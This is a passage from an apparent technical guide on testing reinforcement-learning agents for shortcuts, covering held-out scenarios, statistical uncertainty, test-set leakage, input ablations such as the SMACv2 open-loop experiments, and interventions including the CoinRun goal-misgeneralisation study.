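Values between the trained ones are an easy test, because a response that works at 10 and 20 squares usually works at 15. They mainly catch agents that have learned a separate routine for each value. Values beyond the trained range are much harder for agents to handle. In *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Azad, Kim and colleagues trained PPO agents on short football situations and then changed where the players started. In one situation, two attackers start on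 the left of the pitch and try to score. The agents reached an average goal difference of about 0.6, where 1 would mean scoring every time, but they failed when the players started in the mirror-image positions on the right. The performance of agents trained to defend dropped less in their own tests. Azad and colleagues conjecture that this is because starting positions had varied more in the defensive training.

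The agents may have failed on the mirrored pitch because they had learned a routine tied to the left side, or because their networks produced poor actions for inputs unlike any in training. Testing new combinations of familiar elements reduces this ambiguity. *RoboScape-R* (2025) describes training a robot to put a lemon on a plate and a peach in a bowl, then asking it to put the lemon in the bowl and the peach on the plate. A robot that has learned always to put the lemon on the plate will reach for the wrong container, so an observer can see which rule it followed.

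Kirk and colleagues rank new combinations as easier for an agent than values beyond the trained range. The table's order is different because it is based on how well scenarios expose shortcuts. An agent with a sound strategy may fail in a longer corridor, and that failure wouldn't show whether it had learned "red means left". A red maze with the goal on the right is a better test because the shortcut and the sound strategy lead in different directions.

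To test new combinations of features, the developer has to suspect which cue the agent relies on, because there are too many combinations to test one by one. If two training scenarios differ in ten features with two values each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and training covers two of them, leaving 1,022 untested.

### Leaving out each scenario in turn

A held-out scenario differs from the training scenarios in many features at once, including some the developer never listed. With k scenarios, the developer can train k agents, each with a different scenario left out, and test each agent on the scenario it didn't train on. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this procedure for image classifiers, and *LatentGym* (2026) applies it to a language model across four environments.

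Rotating the held-out scenario matters because any one scenario may be unusually easy or hard. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) warns that results depend heavily on which one the researchers leave out. The individual scores are therefore worth reporting alongside the average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as four scores of 0.7, but only the first set includes a near-total failure on one scenario.

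Rotation tests the training method, not the finished agent. The deployed agent has usually trained on all k scenarios, so none of them is new to it. Poor scores from the rotated agents are a reason to distrust the deployed agent, but it trained on one more scenario than they did and may have learned a different rule.

The method also needs more than a few scenarios. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a study of image classifiers, avoids it partly because it multiplies the number of training runs and partly because holding out one of only two training sets removes much of the data. In reinforcement learning, rotating through two scenarios also leaves each agent training on just one. That agent has no need to tell scenarios apart, so the test cannot show what an agent trained on both would do. A held-out test for the wildfire coordinator therefore needs a third region.

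Training on more scenarios can raise an agent's score on one held-out test and lower it on another, so one result may not predict the other. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) trained PPO agents to navigate simulated indoor scenes, then tested them on new pairs of starting points and goals in the training scenes and on 14 unfamiliar scenes. Agents trained on four scenes did better in the unfamiliar scenes than agents trained on one, but worse on new pairs in the training scenes. Song suspects that similar pairs required different routes in different scenes, which made the geometry harder to learn.

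*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes scoring robots separately on unseen objects, unseen environments, unseen tasks, and unseen combinations of task and environment, then averaging the scores, weighted by how often each case is likely to occur in use. The average estimates how useful the robot will be, but the separate scores are more informative for finding shortcuts.

### Putting a score on a scale

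A raw score in a new scenario means little by itself. Suppose an agent scores 50 in each of two held-out scenarios, C and D. In each scenario, the developer compares it with an agent that acts at random, one that follows a simple hand-written rule (a heuristic), and a specialist trained on that scenario alone.

| | Scenario C | Scenario D |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10 | 10 |
| Heuristic | 30 | 60 |
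| The agent under test | 50 | 50 |
| Specialist | 55 | 90 |

A useful scale sets the heuristic at 0 and the specialist at 1:

scaled score = (agent − heuristic) / (specialist − heuristic)

In C, the agent gets (50 − 30) / (55 − 30) = 0.8, close to the specialist. In D, it gets (50 − 60) / (90 − 60) = −0.33, so the hand-written rule does better. Comparing agents with a heuristic matters most where engineers already rely on one. *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (Salvatori, Vannella and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that adjust the timing of mobile phones' switches between network cells. Procgen instead scales returns with fixed constants for each game, chosen to approximate the lowest and highest possible returns. Constants take less work, but they correct for the difficulty of a whole game, not of a particular scenario.

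Applying the scale to training scenarios as well gives a fairer measure of the generalisation gap. If the agent scores 0.9 on this scale in training and 0.8 in C, its performance has dropped only slightly, regardless of the difference in raw scores.

When the specialist barely beats the heuristic, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies noise. The specialist may also have memorised the scenario, as the CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels seem to have done, and would then score higher than any agent new to the scenario could. Testing the specialist on fresh levels of its own scenario removes part of this advantage, but it will still have learned whatever stays constant across levels. A scaled score somewhat below 1 is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

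### Why training needs several seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents that have learned different rules. Suppose the agents from ten runs average 0.5 in the crossed mazes, where wall colour points the wrong way. All ten might rely on wall colour half the time, or five might have learned "go to the goal" and score 1 while the other five learned "red means left" and score 0. A developer choosing one to deploy therefore needs each agent's score as well as the average.

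The training algorithm affects how much results vary between runs. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) trained four kinds of agent with ten seeds each, using 3,300 driving scenarios for training and 650 for testing. Training results were consistent across seeds for agents trained with DQN but varied for those trained with PPO.

Seeds are one source of luck among several. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, choosing the training settings, initial weights and data splits afresh each time, which required training 45,900 networks. They argue that otherwise one method might beat another only because its search for good settings happened to go well. Few reinforcement learning projects have enough compute for this, but Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues took a step in the same direction that needs less compute,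 drawing new CoinRun training levels for every seed.

### A thousand episodes, one scenario

Suppose an agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 episodes in a held-out scenario. The standard error, which measures how far a success rate would typically stray from its true value by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. This is a precise estimate of how the agent does in that scenario. It gives almost no information about how it would do in another, because all 1,000 episodes share the same map, opponents and other fixed features. If one of those features happens to suit the agent's shortcut, it does so 1,000 times.

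Now suppose the developer spreads the 1,000 episodes over ten scenarios, 100 in each, and the success rates are 80, 35, 90, 60, 20, 75, 85, 40, 70 and 45 per cent. The average is 60 per cent. There are two ways to calculate its standard error, and they measure different kinds of uncertainty.

If these ten scenarios are the only ones that matter, the uncertainty comes from the limited number of episodes in each. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, uses the formula for this case:

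standard error = (1/T) × √( Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) / n )

Here T is the number of tasks or scenarios, n is the number of episodes in each, and pₜ is the success rate in scenario t. With the ten rates above, the result is 1.4 points.

If the ten scenarios stand for a larger population, the main uncertainty is which ten the developer happened to choose. The calculation then treats each scenario's success rate as a single observation:

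standard error = s / √T

where s is the standard deviation of the ten rates. It equals 23.8 points, so the standard error is 7.5 points, more than five times as large. The 95 per cent interval for the average over the population runs from about 43 to 77 per cent. Running 100 times as many episodes in the same ten scenarios would cut the first standard error to 0.14 points but would hardly change the second.

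The second formula cannot be computed with one scenario, because a standard deviation requires at least two observations. In this sense, the original 1,000 episodes are a sample of one. Their score of 80 per cent was well above the average of 60, and the developer could not have known this from those episodes alone.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that adds records without adding scenarios. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) tested seven language-model agents and checkpoints (saved stages of training) on 350 scenarios, with three prompts each. Replaying the responses under two settings produced 14,700 scored records, but the paper states that the replays, prompts and checkpoints do not create independent scenarios. Even separate scenarios may be less independent than they look. For example, ten maps of the same valley with different starting points are more like ten levels of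 one scenario than ten scenarios.

The interval for a population also assumes that the developer drew the scenarios from it at random. Hand-picked scenarios are rarely a random sample, and a developer who picks the most interesting or convenient ones may overestimate or underestimate the population's average. A written description of the intended population makes random sampling easier. For example, if the agent is supposed to work in any coastal region with dry summers, the developer can list such regions and draw from the list at random.

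Comparing agents is easier than estimating their absolute performance. When every agent faces the same scenarios and levels, as in *Evo-DexBench*, the developer can subtract one agent's score from another's in each scenario, which cancels much of the difference in difficulty between scenarios. The number of scenarios still limits how far the comparison applies to other scenarios.

All this means held-out testing takes a lot of resources. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) criticises the current practice of counting successes across many unseen environments for this reason, and proposes evaluating agents with a separate neural network trained on expert demonstrations.

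### What low and high scores can mean

An agent may score badly in a held-out scenario because it relied on a shortcut, because the scenario is harder, or because the scenario requires a skill that training never taught. A specialist's score helps show whether difficulty is the cause. If the specialist also does badly, the scenario may be too hard for this training method. If it does well, the scenario is solvable, and the agent lacks something needed to solve it.

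A low score on a held-out scenario does not prove that an agent learned a shortcut, even if the agent can learn the scenario with more training. Azad and colleagues tested a football agent that had trained on full matches and won them by an average of seven goals. They placed it in a situation where two unmarked teammates stood near the opponents' goal. A person would pass to them, but the agent averaged a goal difference of only 0.1. After further training on a mirror image of the situation, it averaged 0.67 on the original, which shows that it could learn the task. These scores could mean that the agent had won its matches with a trick that worked only against those opponents, but they could also mean that it had seldom encountered unmarked teammates and never learned to look for them.

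The way an agent fails is often more informative than its failure rate. A score well below random, like that of "red means left" in the crossed mazes, suggests that the agent is competently following the wrong rule. In longer tasks, the developer can check whether the agent repeats a routine from one of its training scenarios.

High scores can also be misread. The held-out scenario may be easy, in which case a random agent or a heuristic will score well in it too. It may also contain the cue that the shortcut relies on. In the penetration-testing study, most types of agent did best on networks of seven machines, although networks of five and six are smaller. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which always puts the seventh machine in a predictable place, so agents can learn to go for it. New networks from the same generator have the same regularity. The score of 167 on new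 networks is good evidence that the agents had not merely memorised particular networks, but part of that score may depend on a habit that would fail on networks built in another way.

Before relying on a high score, a developer can list the features the held-out scenario shares with the training scenarios and identify which ones a shortcut could use. For example, if a third region has its steepest slopes on the same side of the map as the two training regions, success there does not show whether the agent relies on a rule based on that side.

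### How held-out scenarios leak into training

Developers choose learning rates, network sizes and stopping points by comparing results. If they compare results on the held-out scenarios, they select agents that happen to suit those scenarios, even though the agents never trained on them.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score can easily inflate that score. Suppose a developer saves 50 checkpoints, all with a true success rate of 60 per cent in the held-out scenarios, and chance shifts each measured rate by about 4 points. If these errors are independent, the best checkpoint will on average appear to score 69 per cent. The extra nine points are due to chance and would on average disappear in a new test. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has 50 checkpoints to choose from, because it evaluates agents every 20,000 steps over a million steps of training. It reports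 scores from the step with the best overall result on the evaluation tasks. Averaging over tasks and five seeds limits the effect of chance, but scores chosen this way still tend to be too high.

Using test data to select models can make a new method appear to be an advance when it isn't. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains reported for new methods on a set of coloured digits disappeared once researchers stopped selecting models this way. When selection on test data is unavoidable, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend disclosing it and limiting access to the data. In their own study, they allowed each method 20 evaluations on the test data, one for each choice of settings, and used only the final checkpoint. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that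 several test domains are safer than one, because it is harder to find settings that suit all of them by luck.

Selecting agents on fresh levels of the training scenarios avoids this leak but does not help the developer reject "red means left". It is better to divide the scenarios into three groups: one for training, one for choosing among agents, and one for a single final test. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) applies this principle to language-model agents by fixing its held-out tasks in advance and keeping them separate from the tasks used to decide which changes to accept.

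Held-out scenarios can also leak into training through the developer's decisions. *Learning When to Withdraw* used the final checkpoint instead of selecting one on its reported test scenarios, but it does not describe those scenarios as an untouched final test, because its training curriculum and measuring tools had developed alongside earlier evaluations. If a developer sees an agent fail in a held-out region and responds by adding more wind to the training fires, that region has slightly influenced training, and the developer needs another one for the final test.

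When there are few scenarios, splitting them three ways leaves little to train on, and rotation can help again. Given five scenarios, the developer sets aside one for the final test and another for choosing the settings, trains on the remaining three, and repeats this for every pair. There are ten pairs, so comparing 20 settings takes 200 training runs. Then, for each test scenario, the developer trains an agent on the other four, using the settings that scored best when that scenario was set aside for the final test. This adds five runs, for a total of 205, or 615 with three seeds. Even then, the result is based on only five scenarios.

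## What does taking information away from the agent reveal?

In an ablation, the developer removes or scrambles one of the agent's inputs and measures how much worse the agent does. This is a more direct way to find out which feature the agent relies on than a held-out test, which can show that the agent fails in a new scenario but rarely shows why. An ablation also needs no new scenarios, so it works even when the developer has only two.

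### How an ablation works

Suppose a developer suspects that an agent recognises each scenario from its map coordinates. The developer runs the trained agent on the same levels twice, once with its normal inputs and once with other values in place of the coordinates. The network's weights stay the same. If Jᵢ is the average return in scenario i, the effect of replacing an input x is

dropᵢ(x) = Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π with x replaced).

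Almost any disturbance affects a network slightly, so the developer repeats the test with a control, an input of similar size and range that is unrelated to the task or the scenario. For example, an agent might normally score 0.90 in both scenarios, and 0.86 in both when the control input is replaced. Replacing its coordinates instead lowers the score to 0.50 in scenario A and 0.88 in scenario B. The drop in A is ten times the control's, while the drop in B is smaller than the control's. The agent therefore relies on its coordinates only in A, which the average score of 0.69 would not have shown.

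A cue can change an agent's behavior without much changing its return. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a misleading label made the agent search the web far more often but hardly changed its accuracy. Comparing the agent's action probabilities as well as its returns is therefore worthwhile.

The developer can also hide the information that a sound strategy would need. In the red and blue maze, an agent that follows "go to the goal" has to guess when it can't see the goal, and its score falls from 1.0 to 0.5. An agent that follows "red means left" still scores 1.0, which shows that it doesn't need to see the goal.

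### What the policy uses and what the task needs

Replacing an input of a trained agent shows whether that policy uses the input. To find out whether the task requires it, the developer has to train new agents without the input and compare them with agents trained with it, using several seeds for each.

Removing the coordinates from a trained agent is most informative when new agents are also trained without them. If the trained agent fails without its coordinates but the new agents do well, the first agent was relying on something the task does not require. This is consistent with a shortcut, although the new agents may have found a different one. If the new agents also do worse, the coordinates probably carried useful information that the other inputs lacked, for example about a hidden wind that differs between regions.

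Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined both questions for one kind of information, the agent's memory of earlier observations. They studied 37 scenarios in which agents have to cooperate, including simulated combat, cooking and the card game Hanabi. To measure use, they estimated

I(H; A | O),

which is how much the history H reveals about the action A beyond what the current observation O already reveals. As a control, they shuffled the order of each agent's actions within an episode and estimated the quantity again. The real value was higher than the average shuffled one in all 37 scenarios. To measure need, they trained agents with and without memory, using ten seeds each. Memory significantly improved returns in only 16 scenarios.

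The figure of 37 out of 37 is based on a lenient test of whether agents use history. For each scenario, Tessera and colleagues took the highest value from any agent under any training method, so slight dependence in one agent was enough for the scenario to count. The value is also a correlation, and history can help predict an action without influencing it.

The figure of 16 depends on how the agents learned. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards and must infer them from other players' clues, so memory ought to help. It gave no significant advantage, which the researchers attribute to the training algorithms not using it well. Retraining an agent without an input therefore shows what a given training method can do without it, which is not always the same as what the task requires.

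### Winning StarCraft battles without seeing them

The best-known retraining ablation was run on SMAC, the set of StarCraft II combat scenarios described earlier. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is nearby, and the team fights enemies controlled by the game's built-in program. Each of the original scenarios used the same units and starting positions every time.

If nothing in a scenario is random, the same actions always lead to the same situations. Some fixed sequence of actions is then as good as any strategy, and an agent can follow it by looking only at the time step. *SMACv2* tested how close SMAC comes to this extreme by comparing open-loop agents, which saw only the time step and their own agent number, with agents that also saw everything SMAC normally provides.

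They used two algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, with three random seeds for each. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams, in which the value function takes the state of the whole battle as input during training. QMIX extends DQN to teams by learning a value for each agent's actions and combining these into a value for the team. They trained open-loop QMIX agents only on maps that MAPPO had not fully solved.

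*SMACv2* plots the win rates as curves over 10 million training steps. The table describes the results for each map and gives ranges where they can be read from the plots' axes.

| Map | Allies v enemies | Open-loop agents compared with fully observing agents |
|---|---|---|
| bane_vs_bane | 24 v 24 | No visible difference with MAPPO, and both win roughly 80 per cent of battles or more |
| 2s3z | 5 v 5 | No visible difference with MAPPO |
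| 1c3s5z | 9 v 9 | No visible difference with MAPPO |
| 3s5z | 8 v 8 | No visible difference with MAPPO |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 v 9 | Win often with both algorithms, but much less than fully observing agents |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 v 30 | Same pattern, although even fully observing MAPPO agents win less than 60 per cent |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 v 64 | MAPPO learns nothing, but QMIX does well |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 v 6 | No good policy |
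| 6h_vs_8z | 6 v 8 | No good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 v 9 | No good policy |
| corridor | 6 v 24 | No good policy |

Open-loop QMIX agents also did well on the MMM2 map. Of the maps in the table that open-loop agents could win, D4MARL's reference page on the benchmark, *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, classes 3s5z, 8m_vs_9m and 2c_vs_64zg as hard.

A low open-loop win rate does not prove that a map requires agents to observe the battle. On 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop QMIX agents succeeded although open-loop MAPPO agents learned nothing, so a test with only MAPPO could have led to the wrong conclusion that the map requires observation. The four maps where no open-loop agent succeeded might also be winnable without observation.

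The researchers also let SMAC restrict the open-loop agents to the actions available at each moment, which include attacking an enemy only when that enemy is in range. An agent with a fixed order of preference, such as "attack enemy 1, otherwise attack enemy 2, otherwise advance", will therefore respond to the battle to some extent without observing it. Some of the wins may have depended on this.

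Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, removed the time step as well as the observations. In their prediction game, four agents each choose an action at every step and also predict what the others will choose. Normally each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions. Agents with memory scored 9.97 with these observations and 8.94 with none, and agents without memory scored 9.59 and 9.23. An agent with neither memory nor observations gets the same input at every step, so its action probabilities never change. Such agents still scored nearly as well as those with observations, because they had trained together and could settle on actions that were easy to predict.

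### What ordinary agents use, and how SMACv2 changed the maps

A second experiment in *SMACv2* came closer to showing what ordinary agents rely on. The researchers recorded thousands of episodes played by trained QMIX agents, then trained a new network to predict those agents' value estimates from the same episodes with some inputs set to zero. Hiding a feature raises the prediction error only if the feature affects the values and cannot be inferred from the remaining inputs.

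Even with every feature hidden, the errors in predicting values were small. On corridor, the typical error was 7.8 per cent of the average value, compared with 3.7 per cent when nothing was hidden. The researchers take such results as a sign that the agents' policies need not generalise well. This evidence is indirect, because agents choose actions by comparing values, and the differences between values can be smaller than the error. Open-loop agents never learned to win on corridor, although the values there were easy to predict.

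SMACv2, the new version of the benchmark, makes three changes. It draws the units in each team at random from three types. It also randomises the starting positions, so that the enemies either mirror the allies' positions or surround the allies along four diagonals. Units also see and attack at distances closer to those in the real game, which makes the unit types differ more. An agent no longer has advance information about which unit it will control or where it will start.

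Open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps, including those where ordinary agents won often. Observations also mattered more on the new maps in the value-prediction experiment, where hiding every feature raised the error by 12 to 18 percentage points on the three new maps tested, compared with at most about 7 on the original ones. MessySMAC, from *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023), also randomises the start of each battle and makes the observations unreliable by randomly reversing the sign of their values.

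These changes prevent agents from winning by replaying one sequence, but other shortcuts remain possible because SMACv2 draws its training and test battles from the same distribution. In the mirrored battles, for example, an agent can always infer the enemies' starting positions from its own team's positions. A policy that relies on this would fail against enemies placed independently of its team.

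### Testing a scenario identifier

Many agents receive a direct label for the scenario. For example, *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) trains one agent on as many as 50 robot-arm tasks and adds a one-hot identifier to the observation. In the red and blue maze, the identifier could be (1, 0) in scenario A and (0, 1) in scenario B. A developer can set the identifier to zero, shuffle it, or swap it for the other scenario's identifier.

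| Test | If the score barely changes | If the score falls sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | The agent can manage without the identifier while its other inputs are intact | The agent uses the identifier, or the unfamiliar input disrupts the network |
| Shuffle between episodes | Wrong identifiers seldom mislead the agent | Wrong identifiers mislead the agent, or conflict with its other inputs |
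| Swap for another scenario's | The agent follows its other inputs when they conflict with the identifier | If it carries out the other scenario's routine, the identifier selects the routine. If it does neither routine, the conflict may have disrupted it |

Setting the identifier to (0, 0) isn't neutral, because the agent never received that input in training. The network's first layer normally adds a set of learned weights for whichever slot contains the 1. With two zeros it adds neither set, so the later layers receive signals unlike any they learned to handle.

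Shuffling uses only real identifiers. The developer should draw one at the start of each episode and keep it fixed, because identifiers never changed partway through an episode in training. Some draws will be correct by chance. If k scenarios are equally common, the expected score is

(1/k) × score with the right identifier + ((k − 1)/k) × score with a wrong one.

An agent that scores 1.0 with the right identifier and 0.2 with the wrong one will average 0.6 when identifiers are shuffled between two scenarios, and 0.28 with ten. With two scenarios, the measured drop is therefore 0.4, only half the 0.8 drop that a wrong identifier causes.

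Swapping makes every identifier wrong, so an agent that relies on identifiers should act as if it were in the other scenario. If the agent receives B's identifier in scenario A and turns right, although the goal is visibly on the left, it is following the identifier instead of what it sees. In longer tasks, the developer can check whether the agent starts the other scenario's routine. A later section applies these tests to the wildfire coordinator.

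None of these outcomes alone proves that using the identifier is a shortcut, because the identifier may be the agent's only evidence of something relevant, such as a hidden wind. Retraining without the identifier can help show whether the agent needs it.

### Why deleting the identifier may change nothing

If a developer removes the identifier and retrains the agent, it may get the same scores and still use a separate routine for each scenario. Wall colour identifies the maze just as well as the label did. On a larger map, the layout, the coordinates or the number of opponents might also identify the scenario.

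In *CIDER*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a single robot policy that learned six tasks, including plugging in a connector and closing a phone box, and succeeded in all 100 trials of each. Its network takes pictures from two cameras, and the description of its inputs includes no task identifier, but the pictures are enough to distinguish a connector from a phone box. This shows how easily an agent can tell scenarios apart without a label, although doing so isn't a shortcut here, because the objects determine what the robot has to do.

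Before retraining, the developer can train a small classifier to predict the scenario from the agent's other inputs, to check whether deleting the identifier would remove any information. If the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on new levels, the agent can probably recognise the scenario without the identifier too, so an unchanged score after deletion is little evidence of whether it does.

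### Blanked inputs are unfamiliar

Zero is often a meaningful value. An enemy with zero health is dead, and one at zero distance is touching the agent. An agent that fails when inputs are set to zero may be responding sensibly to false information.

With Li and colleagues' robot, removing an input could also make one task look like another. Five of the robot's six tasks need only one camera, so the second picture is entirely black in those tasks. The sixth, placing a tray of computer chips, uses both cameras. Suppose a developer blacked out the second camera to see whether the robot needs it for the tray. In training, a black picture appeared only in the other five tasks, so the change would remove the view and also suggest a different task. If the robot then failed, the developer could not tell which effect was responsible.

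A better method is to replace the input with values recorded in other episodes. Coordinates from another episode of the same scenario hide the agent's exact position but still reveal the scenario, while coordinates from a different scenario misrepresent both. If the second replacement lowers the agent's performance much more than the first, the agent may be using its coordinates to recognise the scenario.

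Recorded values can still produce impossible combinations, such as an enemy's position from one episode and a report from another that no enemy is in sight. Replacing closely linked inputs together, with values from the same moment of the same episode, avoids many of these contradictions. Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs altogether, because the new network learns with the information already missing.

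### Redundant cues hide each other

When several inputs carry the same information, removing any one of them may not make the agent perform worse. Suppose the red and blue mazes also have different floors, and the agent receives a scenario identifier. The agent ignores the goal and looks at the wall colour, the floor and the identifier, then acts according to whichever scenario at least two of them indicate. The developer now replaces some of these cues with their values from the other scenario.

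| Cues replaced | Cues still correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Wall colour | 2 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Identifier | 2 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Wall colour and identifier | 1 of 3 | 0.0 |

The joint ablation shows that the agent depends completely on wall colour and the identifier, although the developer might conclude from the two single ablations that it uses neither.

*SMACv2* found the same pattern in its value-prediction experiment on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Hiding the allies' latest actions hardly affected the error. Hiding everything else about the allies, such as their health and position, raised the error only from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent of the average value. Hiding both raised it to 7.6 per cent, because the network had been able to infer much of each set of features from the other.

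Lists of available actions can also compensate for missing observations. A harder variant of *SMACv2* prevents most of a team from seeing an enemy that one member has already spotted. This restriction made little difference to the agents' success when they had a list of available actions, but it mattered much more once the researchers removed the list. They think the list let agents favour attacking at all times because it ruled out impossible attacks. A later section describes a similar ablation of valid-action lists for language-model agents in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds.

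Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs have 1,023 combinations. A quicker method is to replace every input that might reveal the scenario, then restore them one at a time. In the maze, the agent scores 0.5 when all three cues are drawn at random. With the correct wall colour restored, it goes wrong only when both other cues are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, so its score rises to 0.75. The increase shows that the agent uses wall colour, which the single ablation did not show.

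## What does changing a scenario's details while keeping its task reveal?

A developer can create an altered scenario by changing one detail and keeping the task and its solution. The agent sees a complete and consistent world, which avoids the contradictory inputs that can arise when an ablation removes some of the agent's inputs.

In the red and blue maze, the developer could keep the walls red and move the goal to the right. A left turn would then be evidence that the agent had learned "red means left". A failure in a held-out scenario could have several causes, because many features differ at once.

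The developer can change a feature that should affect the agent's behaviour, such as the goal's position, or one that should not, such as the colour of the walls. Moving the goal doesn't require the developer to guess what the shortcut is, because an agent that fails to follow the goal must be relying on something else. Repainting the walls only tests whether the agent relies on their colour, a cue the developer already suspects.

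### Observing and intervening

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues used a maze much like the red and blue one, with a reward pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped corridor and a floor of grass or sand. They trained agent A on only two of the four combinations, in which the floor always indicated the pill's side, and agent B on all four. Watching the agents in A's training mazes does not distinguish them, since both went left with an estimated probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left.

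The researchers then chose the pill's side independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536. When they set the floor instead, it determined agent A's choice about 99 per cent of the time, while agent B went to each side about equally often.

Let T be the side the agent chooses, R the pill's side and F the floor. Observation alone gives

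P(T = left | R = left) = Σ over F of P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F | R = left)

whereas intervening on the pill gives

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ over F of P(T = left | F, R = left) × P(F).

Only the weights at the end differ. In the observed mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so that floor has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0. Under the intervention, each floor has a weight of about ½. An agent that always follows the floor goes left with probability 1 on the floor paired with left pills and 0 on the other. Its overall probability of going left is therefore 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 under observation and 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 0.5 under intervention, close to the measured 0.536.

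Moving the pill showed that agent A did not follow it. Déletang and colleagues point out that finding what an agent follows instead can be much harder, although in this maze the floor was the only other feature to test.

A second experiment shows why the results of an intervention should be broken down. Two agents learned to collect a reward in a square room, one with the reward anywhere in the room and the other with it only in the southern quadrant. Both almost always succeeded when the reward was in the south. When the researchers moved the reward around the room, the first agent succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time in every quadrant. The second succeeded 99 per cent of the time in the south, 71 per cent in the west, 51 per cent in the east and 23 per cent in the north. A developer who saw only its average of 61 per cent might conclude that it was mediocre everywhere. With the separate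 figures, the developer can divide the weaker quadrants further to find where the failures begin.

An intervention can also come partway through an episode. In another maze, a tile at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor. An agent without memory learned to walk along a different wall for each tile, so its position indicated which way to turn. It reached the correct side about 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, that rate fell to 10.7 per cent for one tile and 0.4 per cent for the other. An agent with memory recovered from the push and still chose correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. The push has the same effect as the patch of ice in Suau and colleagues' maze.

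### Moving the coin

In CoinRun's usual levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on these levels and then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation.

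An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed visible coins less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on them.

Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. A small share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut can therefore be enough in practice, although the theorem described earlier shows that this is not guaranteed.

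A small amount of variation helped less in a maze where agents search for cheese than it did in CoinRun. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training improved their behaviour, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still nearly works when the cheese is close by, whereas the random CoinRun levels could put the coin anywhere.

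The CoinRun agents' behaviour fits at least two rules, "run right" and "go to the wall at the end". To test which one the agent followed, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept running right. The value function had learned a different rule, because it predicted the highest returns just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

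### Lost skill or a changed goal

A low score in an altered scenario can mean that the agent has lost its skill or that it is using its skill to pursue a different goal. Langosco and colleagues counted these failures separately. If an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, they counted a failure of capability. If it reached the end without the coin, they counted it as pursuing the wrong goal. They consider the second kind of failure potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

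Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of P(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over rules d of P(τ | d) × P(d)

The probability p_agent is how likely the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The probability p_device is how likely the path is if the agent is following some fixed rule that nobody optimised for a goal. The agent has the wrong goal if its reward is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. In a small grid world, one policy walked to where the goal used to be, and this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it requires a prior probability for every possible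 goal.

A simpler check is to score the same episodes twice, once for the intended goal and once for the suspected wrong one. An agent that reaches the coin in 20 per cent of episodes and the end of the level in 95 per cent has kept its skill. If both figures are 20 per cent, the agent has probably lost that skill. More practice may be enough to restore lost skill, but correcting a wrong goal requires training levels in which that goal earns less reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax-regret training, covered in a later section, to find such levels automatically.

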